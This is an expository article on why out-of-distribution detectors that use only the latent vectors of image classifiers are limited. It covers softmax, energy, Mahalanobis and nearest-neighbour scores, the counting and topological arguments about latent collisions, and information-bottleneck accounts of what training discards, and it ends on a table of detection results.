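# Limits of out-of-distribution detection from the latent vectors of deep encoders

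## What does an out-of-distribution detector see of an image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. In image recognition, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and the detector is a much smaller procedure that runs alongside it. Many detectors use only the latent vector, a short list of numbers that the network computes from the picture before it assigns a class. How well these detectors can work therefore depends on what information about the picture the latent vector retains.

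Classifiers need a detector because they always answer with a class from their list. A network trained on cats and dogs will label an airplane "cat" or "dog". Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, call the label on such an input meaningless. The network's confidence in it is often high all the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The airplane may get a confident label because it has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions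 far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, almost always have high confidence far from the training data.

The detector should flag these inputs so that the system can abstain, for instance by passing the case to a person. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives two examples where this matters: a self-driving car that encounters new driving conditions, and a medical classifier that is used on patients or under hospital protocols unlike those in its training set.

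### From pixels to a verdict

In the usual pipeline, an encoder f, which is the classifier without its last layer, maps an image x to a latent vector z = f(x). A scoring function d then maps z to a single number d(z). Here, a larger number always means a more suspicious image. The detector flags the image as OOD if d(z) reaches a threshold λ that the designer fixed beforehand.

For example, ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), takes in a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer enlarges this to 64 maps of 112 × 112 numbers (802,816 in all), and later layers shrink it to 512 maps of 7 × 7 (25,088 in all). The last step replaces each map with its average, which produces the latent vector z, with 512 numbers, one for every 294 in the input. Because z is so much smaller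 than the image, many images must share a latent vector, but the sizes alone don't determine which ones.

Each of the 512 maps records how strongly a pattern occurs at 49 positions in the image. Averaging a map keeps the pattern's overall strength but discards where it occurs and how unevenly it is spread across those positions. *DAVIS* (2026) notes that the common scores all start from the averaged vector, so they don't use these spatial statistics.

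To classify, the network multiplies z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. This gives one number per class, the logits ℓ = Wz + b. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

### Four common scores

The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It treats an image as suspicious when the network's top class has a low probability:

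$$d_{\text{softmax}}(z) = -\max_k p_k.$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy, which takes the same logits but skips the division:

$$d_{\text{energy}}(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}.$$

The difference matters because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax. For example, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) differ by five in every class. Both give the top class a probability of 0.9999, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on two real images, a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, and a house number from SVHN, a dataset of digits from street photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave them confidences of 1.00 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so a threshold can separate them.

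The other two scores bypass the logits and measure distances between latent vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean latent vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$d_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

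The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the space, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training vectors of a class hardly vary. This fits best if each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on their own latent vectors, found that it failed, and dropped it. They scale every latent vector to length one and measure the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest training vector:

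$$d_{\text{neighbour}}(z) = \left\| \frac{z}{\|z\|} - u_{(k)} \right\|.$$

Here u₍ₖ₎ is that k-th neighbour, also at length one. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50 on 512-number vectors from a ResNet-18.

These scores use different parts of z. With ten classes, W has ten rows, so the logits depend on at most ten directions of the 512-dimensional latent space. Two latent vectors that differ only along the other 502 directions have identical logits, and therefore the same softmax probability and energy. (With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, W has more rows than z has entries, so the logits may determine z completely.) The Mahalanobis distance uses all 512 directions, and the neighbour distance uses everything except the vector's length. Using more of z does not always improve detection, however. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) attributes the failures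 of the logit scores to unfamiliar images with confident logits, and those of the distance scores to the awkward geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In its comparison, no existing score was best across networks and datasets.

All four scores depend on a new image only through its latent vector z, because the weights W and b, the class means, the covariance and the stored training vectors are fixed before the image arrives. If two images x and x′ have the same latent vector, each of the four scores gives both the same value, and so does any other function of z. A detector whose score depends on the image only through z is called a latent-only detector.

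Some published methods use more than z. Lee and colleagues' full method also changes the image's pixels slightly to lower the distance, and it combines distances from several layers of the network. Two images with the same z can respond differently to the pixel change or differ in an earlier layer, so only the last-layer version without the pixel change is latent-only.

### Counting the errors

A detector can wrongly flag a familiar (in-distribution, ID) image or miss an OOD image. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID images that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD images that it flags. Suppose that five ID images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and five OOD images score 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

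| Flag if the score is at least | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% |

The designer can buy detections with false alarms by lowering the threshold, and no threshold here gives a perfect result. A single figure for the whole trade-off is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it out with ties counted as one half:

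$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[d(z_Q) > d(z_P)] + \tfrac12 \Pr[d(z_Q) = d(z_P)],$$

where z_P and z_Q are the latent vectors of a random ID and a random OOD image. (Their own score runs the other way, which changes nothing in the value.) In the example there are 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image wins three pairs with a score of 4, four with a score of 6, and all five with each of 8, 9 and 10. That makes 22 of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. A coin toss gives 0.5.

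The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so a score can be misleading as a probability and still be useful for detection. For example, the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was usually even more confident about real digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for separating the two.

The AUROC also leaves out how common OOD images are. If one image in a hundred were OOD, the middle threshold in the table would produce 80 correct flags and 1,980 false ones per 10,000 images.

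In practice, designers set the threshold from ID images alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for the neighbour distance. The designer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, computes the neighbour distance of each of the n reference images, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. With 50,000 images and α = 5%, that is the 47,500th. The designer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate, up to sampling error, but the detection rate depends on which OOD images the detector receives.

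Many papers report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but the term has two meanings. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues count ID images as positive, so their figure is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when 95% of ID images are accepted. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD images as positive, so its figure is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD images are flagged.

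### Overlap, near and far

P is the distribution of ID images, and Q is the distribution of OOD images. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. Fang and colleagues define P and Q as overlapping if both have positive density on a region of non-zero measure.

For example, suppose each image is represented by one number, distributed uniformly between 0 and 2 under P and between 1 and 3 under Q. The two densities are equal between 1 and 2, so a value in that range doesn't indicate which distribution the image came from. Flagging everything above 1 catches all of Q, with a false-alarm rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 2 eliminates the false alarms but misses half of Q. No score can achieve an AUROC above 0.875. If Q were instead uniform between 3 and 5, the supports would be disjoint and a threshold of 2.5 would make no errors.

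Two distributions can overlap in the latent space even when their images do not. If each image also had a second number, always 0 under P and always 1 under Q, the distributions would separate perfectly. But if the encoder kept only the first number, the latent distributions would again overlap between 1 and 2, and the ceiling of 0.875 would return.

Benchmarks label Q near-OOD if it closely resembles P and far-OOD if it hardly resembles P at all. When P is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, as near, and datasets of digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's classes cover so much that meaning is a poor guide to how near another dataset is, so for ImageNet they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes "far" there partly a label for datasets that are easy to detect.

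Other papers define near-OOD and far-OOD differently. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD images differ from the training images only in showing new classes (semantic shift), while far-OOD images also differ in style, lighting or quality (covariate shift). Garov and Chaudhuri define far-OOD geometrically, as supports that lie more than some fixed distance apart. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorts datasets into near, mid and far by distances measured with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into comparable vectors. It places house numbers in mid for a CIFAR-10 classifier, whereas Zhang and colleagues place them in far. It is unwise to compare "near-OOD" results from two papers without checking how each defines the term. Datasets can also be near without overlapping. Photographs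 of bottles may look much like photographs of cats to a detector, although no picture belongs to both sets.

The definition of out-of-distribution also differs between theory and benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, since a right answer still exists, and *COOkeD* follows the same rule. Mathematically, blurred photographs come from a different distribution, so a detector that flags them is correct under that definition.

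### Three ways to fail

Detection from the latent vector can fail for three separate reasons, and a poor AUROC alone is not enough to determine which one caused the failure.

The encoder may discard the information that distinguishes ID from OOD images. If it maps both to the same latent vectors in the same proportions, no score computed from the latent vectors alone can separate them, even if its designer knows P and Q exactly.

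The designer of a detector may not know which OOD distribution Q to expect. The latent vectors of ID and OOD images may differ clearly, but the directions that separate them for one Q may not do so for another. A designer who has only ID images therefore has to settle for a general-purpose distance.

The training set may have too few samples. Class means, covariances and nearest neighbours are estimates from a finite training set, and a part of the latent space where P has non-negligible probability may by chance contain no training vector.

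## Must a smaller latent vector lose information?

An encoder that reduces 150,528 numbers to 512 seems certain to lose information, and Liang and colleagues base their case against latent-only detectors on this. They argue that the reduction allows an OOD image to have the same latent vector, and hence the same score, as an ID image, so these detectors have no theoretical guarantee. To support this, they count images and latent vectors, estimate how much of the latent space OOD images cover, and show how to construct colliding images for a linear network. Their conclusion is largely right, but these steps prove different things, and some prove less than they appear to.

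### Counting in bits

Each value in a digital colour image takes 8 bits, so a 224 × 224 image holds 1,204,224 bits, and there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. The latent vector of ResNet-18 has 512 numbers in the float32 format, at 32 bits each. That makes 16,384 bits and at most 2^16,384 different vectors. By the pigeonhole principle (with more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons), some images must share a vector. The average number per vector is

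$$\frac{2^{1{,}204{,}224}}{2^{16{,}384}} = 2^{1{,}187{,}840}.$$

No choice of architecture or training can change this average, which follows from the number of bits. Liang and colleagues instead state the result in terms of dimensions, claiming that an image has a colliding partner whenever z has fewer dimensions than x. This is false in general, and we can find counterexamples with smaller images.

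| Image | Latent vector | Bits in the image | Bits in the vector | Images per vector, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, colour | 512 float32 numbers | 1,204,224 | 16,384 | 2^1,187,840 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 512 float32 numbers | 24,576 | 16,384 | 2^8,192 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 float32 numbers | 24,576 | 32,768 | less than one |

In the last row the encoder cuts 3,072 numbers to 1,024, but different images need not share a latent vector. For example, an encoder can turn each pixel's red, green and blue values r, g and b, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, into the single latent number r + 256g + 65,536b. Every colour then has its own whole number between 0 and 16,777,215, and float32 represents all of these exactly, so the 1,024 latent numbers determine the image completely.

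Even where the count forces collisions, it doesn't determine which images collide. Nearly all of the 2^1,204,224 possible images are noise. As long as there are fewer than 2^16,384 ID images, the pigeonhole principle allows an encoder that gives each ID image its own latent vector and sends all other images to a single leftover vector. This encoder would merge a vast number of images, but all of them would be OOD, so a detector that flagged the leftover vector would never make an error. Nobody knows how to train such an encoder.

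### Do OOD images cover the latent space?

Liang and colleagues try to close this gap with what they call a worst-case analysis. They assume that each OOD image lands on a latent vector chosen uniformly at random, independently of the others. With N images and F vectors, the chance that one particular vector receives no image is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{F}\right)^N \approx e^{-N/F}.$$

Here N/F is about 2^1,187,840, so the chance is practically zero, even when multiplied by the number of vectors, 2^16,384. OOD images would then cover the entire latent space, including every vector that belongs to an ID image.

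No trained encoder scatters images like this. ResNet-18 applies a ReLU to each of its final feature maps before averaging them, so no entry of z can be negative. Only one of the 2^512 possible combinations of signs can occur, so no image can reach most of the latent space.

Measurements also contradict the assumption. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, then followed the signal through the layers of a classifier. Stronger changes produced smaller signals in the later layers. Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which training images vary, and unfamiliar images have less of their signal in those directions. The network's constant terms then dominate, and its outputs drift towards a single cautious answer. This drift appeared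 across eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. So OOD images tend to crowd together, and collisions between them do not harm a detector.

Even if the uniform assumption were true, it would be a poor argument against detection. Liang and colleagues put ImageNet at 14 million images, which occupy fewer than 2^24 latent vectors. A random OOD image would land on one of these vectors with a probability below 2^24/2^16,384, or 2^−16,360, so a detector would practically never encounter such a collision by chance. Full coverage would matter only against someone who deliberately searches for colliding images, as Liang and colleagues successfully did.

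### Directions that the encoder ignores

Their construction for linear networks is more informative, because it starts from a given image. Suppose z = Wx, where x has M numbers and z has K, with K smaller than M. The null space of W is the set of all vectors η with Wη = 0, and it has at least M − K dimensions. Adding any of these vectors to x leaves z unchanged:

$$W(x+\eta) = Wx + W\eta = Wx = z.$$

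For example, take an encoder from three numbers to two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=(x_1+x_3,\;x_2+x_3).$$

The encoder's null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The pixel (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has the latent vector (0.7, 0.8). Adding 0.2 × (1, 1, −1) to the pixel gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), a different colour with the same latent vector.

Liang and colleagues note that the added vector can have any length, so the result can look like garbage. But real pixels have a limited range. If all values must stay between 0 and 1, the multiplier in the example can only run from −0.2 to 0.5, and the black pixel (0, 0, 0) has no partner. Restricting pixels to whole numbers can remove every partner. For example, the colour code above, r + 256g + 65,536b, is a linear map whose null space contains (256, −1, 0), but adding that vector to a valid pixel always takes the red value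 past 255. Null vectors therefore guarantee collisions when pixels can be any real numbers, but for stored images this guarantee also requires that the latent vector have too few bits to give each image a different code.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within a region of input space where the same units stay at zero, it computes f(x) = Ax + c for some fixed matrix A and vector c. For ResNet-18, A has a null space of at least 150,528 − 512 = 150,016 dimensions. An image can move in any direction in this null space without changing z, until it reaches a boundary where some unit switches on or off and A changes. This result is stronger than the pigeonhole principle because it applies to almost every individual image. But it only holds within the region, and if the region is small, the other images in it with the same z may look exactly like the original.

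A ReLU layer can lose information even when its output is no smaller than its input. With a single input x, the output max(x, 0) is zero for all negative inputs, so a second output, max(−x, 0), is needed to recover them. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) generalises this, showing that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be one-to-one on all inputs. The first layer of ResNet-18 has more than five times as many, but this does not guarantee that it is one-to-one, and the later layers shrink.

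### Continuous encoders

Encoders that are not piecewise linear must also lose information if they are continuous, which means that a small enough change in the image makes only a small change in z. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncertainty Principles of Encoding GANs* that the usual components of neural networks, such as convolutions, ReLU and softmax, are all continuous.

No continuous map from an open set of M-dimensional space to K-dimensional space is one-to-one if K is smaller than M. (An open set contains a small ball around each of its points.) The proof uses invariance of domain, a theorem published by L. E. J. Brouwer in 1912, which states that a continuous one-to-one map from an open set into a space of the same dimension has an open image. If an encoder from M to K dimensions were continuous and one-to-one, appending M − K zeros to each latent vector would give a continuous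 one-to-one map from M dimensions to M. The image of this map would lie in a flat slice that contains no M-dimensional ball, so it would not be open, which contradicts Brouwer's theorem.

The result requires the map to be continuous. A discontinuous map can merge two numbers into one without losing information by interleaving their decimals, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Its output can jump between nearby inputs, as when (0.0999, 0) becomes 0.0090909 but (0.1, 0) becomes 0.1.

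Under Brouwer's theorem, the two colliding images could be almost identical. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in *Autoencoding Dynamics* to find collisions between points that are far apart. The theorem's simplest case is a continuous map that assigns a number to each point on a circle. As a point moves halfway round the circle, its number minus the opposite point's number reverses sign, so the difference must be zero somewhere on the way, where the two opposite points share a number. In general, any continuous map from a K-dimensional sphere to K numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same K numbers.

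To apply the theorem to ResNet-18, we can divide a 224 × 224 image into 513 patches of about 98 pixels each and fill each patch with one shade of grey. The mosaics with at least one pure black or pure white patch form the surface of a 513-dimensional cube, which can replace the sphere in the theorem. Whatever the network's weights are, at least one of these mosaics must therefore have the same latent vector as its photographic negative, apart from a possible tiny difference due to rounding. Neither image is ID, so the theorem still doesn't produce a collision between an ID and an OOD image.

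### If natural images lie near a thin surface

The arguments so far apply to all possible images, and photographs are a tiny fraction of these. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a surface of low dimension d, where d numbers are enough to describe any small change. If so, the encoder only has to be one-to-one on that surface to preserve everything about natural images.

In the three-number example, suppose that the third value of every familiar pixel is 0.5. A familiar pixel's latent vector is then (x₁ + 0.5, x₂ + 0.5). This vector determines the pixel exactly, so the encoder loses no information about familiar pixels. But the pixel (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which is off the surface, has the same latent vector as the familiar pixel (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An encoder can therefore preserve ID images perfectly and still give an image that departs from them the same latent vector as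 an ID image.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of the surface of natural images from distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours within it by about 2^d, so the spacing of neighbours indicates d. Their estimates were 26 to 43 for ImageNet and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used. As a check, they generated dog pictures by varying only ten inputs, and the estimates were near ten.

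These figures may well be too low. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports that distance-based methods tend to underestimate dimension. In one test on synthetic data with 70 true dimensions, a leading method that combines distances and angles returned 22.8, because the points varied in overall strength, much as photographs vary in contrast. Pope and colleagues also acknowledge that the surface hypothesis is controversial. Sensor noise alone would give the surface some thickness in every direction.

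If the hypothesis holds, though, a latent vector of 512 numbers has more than enough dimensions to keep different images distinct. *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2023) reviews and extends the relevant theorems. Almost every linear projection to K dimensions is one-to-one on a closed and bounded set of dimension d if K > 2d. A projection W maps two images to the same vector only if their difference lies in the null space of W. Choosing two points on the surface takes 2d free numbers, so the differences form a set of at most 2d dimensions. The null space has M − K dimensions and normally meets this set only at zero if 2d + (M − K) < M, which is the same as K > 2d.

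If collisions of probability zero are acceptable, it is enough that K is greater than d. For example, a bent wire is one-dimensional, and its shadow falls on a two-dimensional wall. The shadow may cross itself, but a random point on the wire has zero probability of lying exactly at a crossing. Barański and colleagues also prove that if the dimension of the distribution exceeds K, almost every projection merges images, even after removing any set of probability zero.

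With d = 43, any K above 86 is enough to avoid every collision. Even if the true dimension were five times as high, K would only have to exceed 430. A similar result holds for nonlinear encoders that stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor. If K is greater than d, adding a random linear map to such an encoder, however small the map, almost surely makes the sum one-to-one on a set of inputs that has probability 1.

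The theorem can also cover the unfamiliar images. *Initialization of Latent Space Coordinates via Random Linear Projections* (2022) points out that a union of smooth surfaces has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional member. If photographs and chest X-rays each lie on a surface of at most 43 dimensions, and no image is on both, then almost every linear encoder with more than 86 outputs never maps a photograph and an X-ray to the same vector. This is the best reply to Liang and colleagues, since most OOD images that a detector encounters are pictures of something. The argument doesn't extend to random noise, which varies in all 150,528 dimensions.

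Two clearly different images can have distinct latent vectors that are so close together that rounding or noise hides the difference. For a typical projection, Barański and colleagues can bound the distance between two images by a constant times the distance between their latent vectors raised to some power below 1 − d/K (about 0.92 for d = 43 and K = 512), but the constant differs from image to image and may have no upper limit.

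### When the latent space barely fits

When an encoder has hardly more latent dimensions than the data surface, the surface's shape matters as well as its dimension. The standard case is the autoencoder, an encoder followed by a decoder trained to rebuild the input from z. Rebuilding every input perfectly requires the encoder to be one-to-one on the data. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that a perfect continuous autoencoder exists exactly when the data surface embeds in the latent space, meaning it fits there without tearing or touching itself. A circle is one-dimensional but does not embed in a line, because any continuous map from the circle to a line sends some pair of opposite points to the same point.

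In the earlier paper *Why should autoencoders work?*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2024) trained an autoencoder with a single latent number on two interlocked circles in three-dimensional space, using 500 points from each. The network cut both circles open and laid them out along a line. It reconstructed most points well but failed in two small regions. Their theorems explain both outcomes. If the latent space has as many dimensions as the surface the data lie on, some autoencoder can reconstruct the surface to any desired accuracy, except on an arbitrarily small part of it. But on a closed surface, such as a circle or a sphere, the largest error is always at least the reach, the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. For a circle of radius 1, the reach is 1. If the latent space has fewer dimensions than the surface, the errors can't be confined to a small part,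 because every patch of the surface, however small, has its own minimum error.

Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, studied the consequences for particle physics, where researchers flag a collision event as anomalous if an autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. Ordinary events near a cut looked anomalous. Real anomalies in a gap in the training data could pass as ordinary, because the network interpolated smoothly across the gap.

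ResNet-18 is far from this borderline. Every smooth d-dimensional surface embeds in a space of 2d dimensions, so a 43-dimensional surface needs at most 86 of the latent vector's 512 dimensions. Topology may cause errors in a narrow autoencoder, but it gives no reason to expect them in an ordinary classifier.

### What a one-to-one encoder still merges

Even when the latent vector has more dimensions than the surface of natural images, images on the surface can share a latent vector with images off it. Around an image inside one of ResNet-18's linear regions, the latent vector stays constant along at least 150,016 independent directions. A 43-dimensional surface cannot contain them all, so some lead off it immediately. Under the surface hypothesis, nearly every natural image therefore shares its latent vector with images outside the support of P. This proves that ID and OOD images collide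 in the strict sense, but not that the OOD images look unfamiliar. A small enough step off the surface only adds faint noise to a photograph of a dog, and a benchmark would still count the result as a dog.

The spare dimensions make accidental collisions rare. The latent vectors of natural images form a surface of at most 43 dimensions in a 512-dimensional space, so most latent vectors correspond to no natural image. Consider a linear encoder that uses all 512 dimensions. The set of images that share a latent vector with some natural image has at most 150,059 of the 150,528 dimensions of image space, with 150,016 from the null space and at most 43 from the surface. This set has zero volume, so an image of random noise belongs to it with probability zero. But someone searching for a collision can start from any photograph and move in any of 150,016 independent directions without changing its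 latent vector.

These favourable results hold for almost every encoder, but training does not produce encoders at random. It can produce one of the exceptions, such as an encoder that discards a difference between images that is irrelevant to every class.

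## What does training lead an encoder to discard?

An encoder's training objective affects which differences between images survive in z more than the size of z does. Suppose two copies of ResNet-18 are trained on the same photographs, one to tell cats from dogs and the other day from night. Both output 512 numbers, but only the second network's training rewards keeping the brightness of the sky. If an unfamiliar image differs from the familiar ones only in something the encoder has discarded, no score computed from z can detect the difference.

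### Paying for bits

The theorems on this subject measure what z retains in bits. The entropy H(a) of a discrete random quantity a is −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a constant. The conditional entropy H(a | b) is the uncertainty about a that remains, on average, for someone who knows b. The mutual information of a and b is the difference:

$$I(a;b) = H(a) - H(a\mid b).$$

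It is zero exactly when a and b are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000 as an objective for choosing z. If y is the class label, the encoder should minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

The first term adds 1 to the loss for every bit that z retains about the image, and the second subtracts β for every bit it retains about the label. For example, suppose an image has just two features, the animal (cat or dog) and the setting (indoors or outdoors). They are independent, each value is equally likely, and the label is the animal. With β = 2, the options for what z retains compare as follows.

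| z records | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and setting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Setting only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording the animal alone is best. The setting costs a bit and earns nothing. (With β below 1, even the animal isn't worth its price, so the theorems consider only encoders that keep all the information about the label.)

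If z is a discrete function of x, then I(x; z) = H(z). Encoders whose z also determines the label y all have I(z; y) = H(y), so they differ only in H(z). This entropy is at least H(y), with equality only if the label also determines z. The best encoder therefore has one latent vector per class. It drops everything independent of the label, and it also drops a dog's breed, which depends strongly on the label.

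What counts as irrelevant depends entirely on y. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective with a different target, a variable that is 0 for ID images and 1 for OOD images. Compression then favours the features that separate the two, but the designer must assume a distribution for the OOD images. The paper also applies the method to the features of an already trained network, and no processing of z can restore what the encoder has lost.

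### Training on one kind of picture

Many practical classifiers see only one domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that such training inevitably removes the information that a detector would need to recognise a picture from another domain. They divide the image into class features x_y and domain features x_d, which identify the domain and are independent of the class features. Their theorem states that if all training images come from one domain, every encoder that determines the label and minimises the bottleneck objective has

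$$I(x_d; z) = 0.$$

The proof follows the argument above, since encoding x_d would raise H(z) without adding information about the label. The paper's example is a classifier that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

The theorem proves less than this suggests. If x_d is constant in the training data, then H(x_d) = 0, so x_d has zero mutual information with z for every encoder, even one that copies the whole image into z. The proof excludes quantities with zero entropy, but the domain label has zero entropy whenever there is only one domain. If x_d instead varies within the domain, as exposure varies among X-rays, the theorem does show that the optimal encoder discards it. But a detector needs to tell X-rays from other pictures, which the training distribution doesn't contain.

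Two encoders can be equally good on the training objective but differ in whether they allow out-of-distribution detection. Let x_y be 0 or 1 for the two classes, and let x_d be 0 in every training image and 1 in every image from another domain. The first encoder computes z = x_y, and the second computes z = x_y + 10x_d. They are identical on the training images, so they have the same loss, both are optimal, and both have I(x_d; z) = 0. On images from the other domain, the first still produces 0 and 1, which makes detection impossible, while the second produces 10 and 11, which makes detection perfect. The bottleneck objective cannot distinguish between the two encoders, so something else in training must determine how an encoder behaves outside the training domain.

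Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, may be one reason encoders discard information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, analyses its effect in a linear model. In this model, an image is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The encoder is z = Ax, and the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights. Weights perpendicular to a increase the penalty without improving the predictions, so the optimal A has none. If an OOD image differs from a familiar one only by a shift δ perpendicular to a, the two have the same latent vector, because Aδ = 0. Unlike the bottleneck theorem, this result covers shifts that never occur in training. It also requires a condition the paper does not list, that the perpendicular variation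 averages zero and is independent of the variation along a. Otherwise, the network could use the perpendicular variation to cancel noise.

How close a network gets to that optimum depends on how long it trains. In a linear layer, a weight whose input is always zero in training receives no gradient, so only weight decay changes it. The ResNet-50 networks in these two papers trained for 300 passes in batches of 256, with a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. At these settings, such a weight would shrink to about a millionth of its initial size on the 46,650 images of colon tissue, but only to about 70% on the 1,245 photographs of rocks, which fill five batches per pass. These estimates are only a rough guide because real networks have many layers and use the same weights for many features.

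### Partial collapse

Yang and colleagues extend *Domain Feature Collapse* to encoders that keep a little domain information by means of Fano's inequality, which relates information to errors. For two domains it reads

$$H_b(e) \ge H(d) - I(d;z),$$

where d is the domain, e is the probability of guessing it wrongly from z, and H_b(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If both domains are equally common, H(d) is 1 bit. A latent vector with 0.1 bits about the domain then forces an error rate of at least 32%, and one with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

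This quantity, which refers to a mixture of two domains, is the right one for detection, but it is not the one in the theorem. On the training data alone, H(d) is zero, so the inequality only requires that H_b(e) not be negative.

The inequality also works in only one direction. Good detection proves that z contains much information about the domain, but poor detection may only reflect a score that uses this information badly. The paper acknowledges this and states that its experiments do not measure I(x_d; z). A classifier trained on labelled latent vectors from both domains would come closer to measuring it.

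### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained networks on 11 single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, butterflies and yoga poses. They withheld a random third of the classes in each dataset to serve as OOD images from the same domain, and repeated this with five different choices. The OOD images from other domains came from eight datasets, including handwritten digits, textures, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

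One of their encoders was DINOv2, which had learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. They used it both frozen, with its original weights, and fine-tuned, with further training on the single domain's labels. The table shows the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. The averages omit the rock dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

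| Encoder and score | Withheld classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2, neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |

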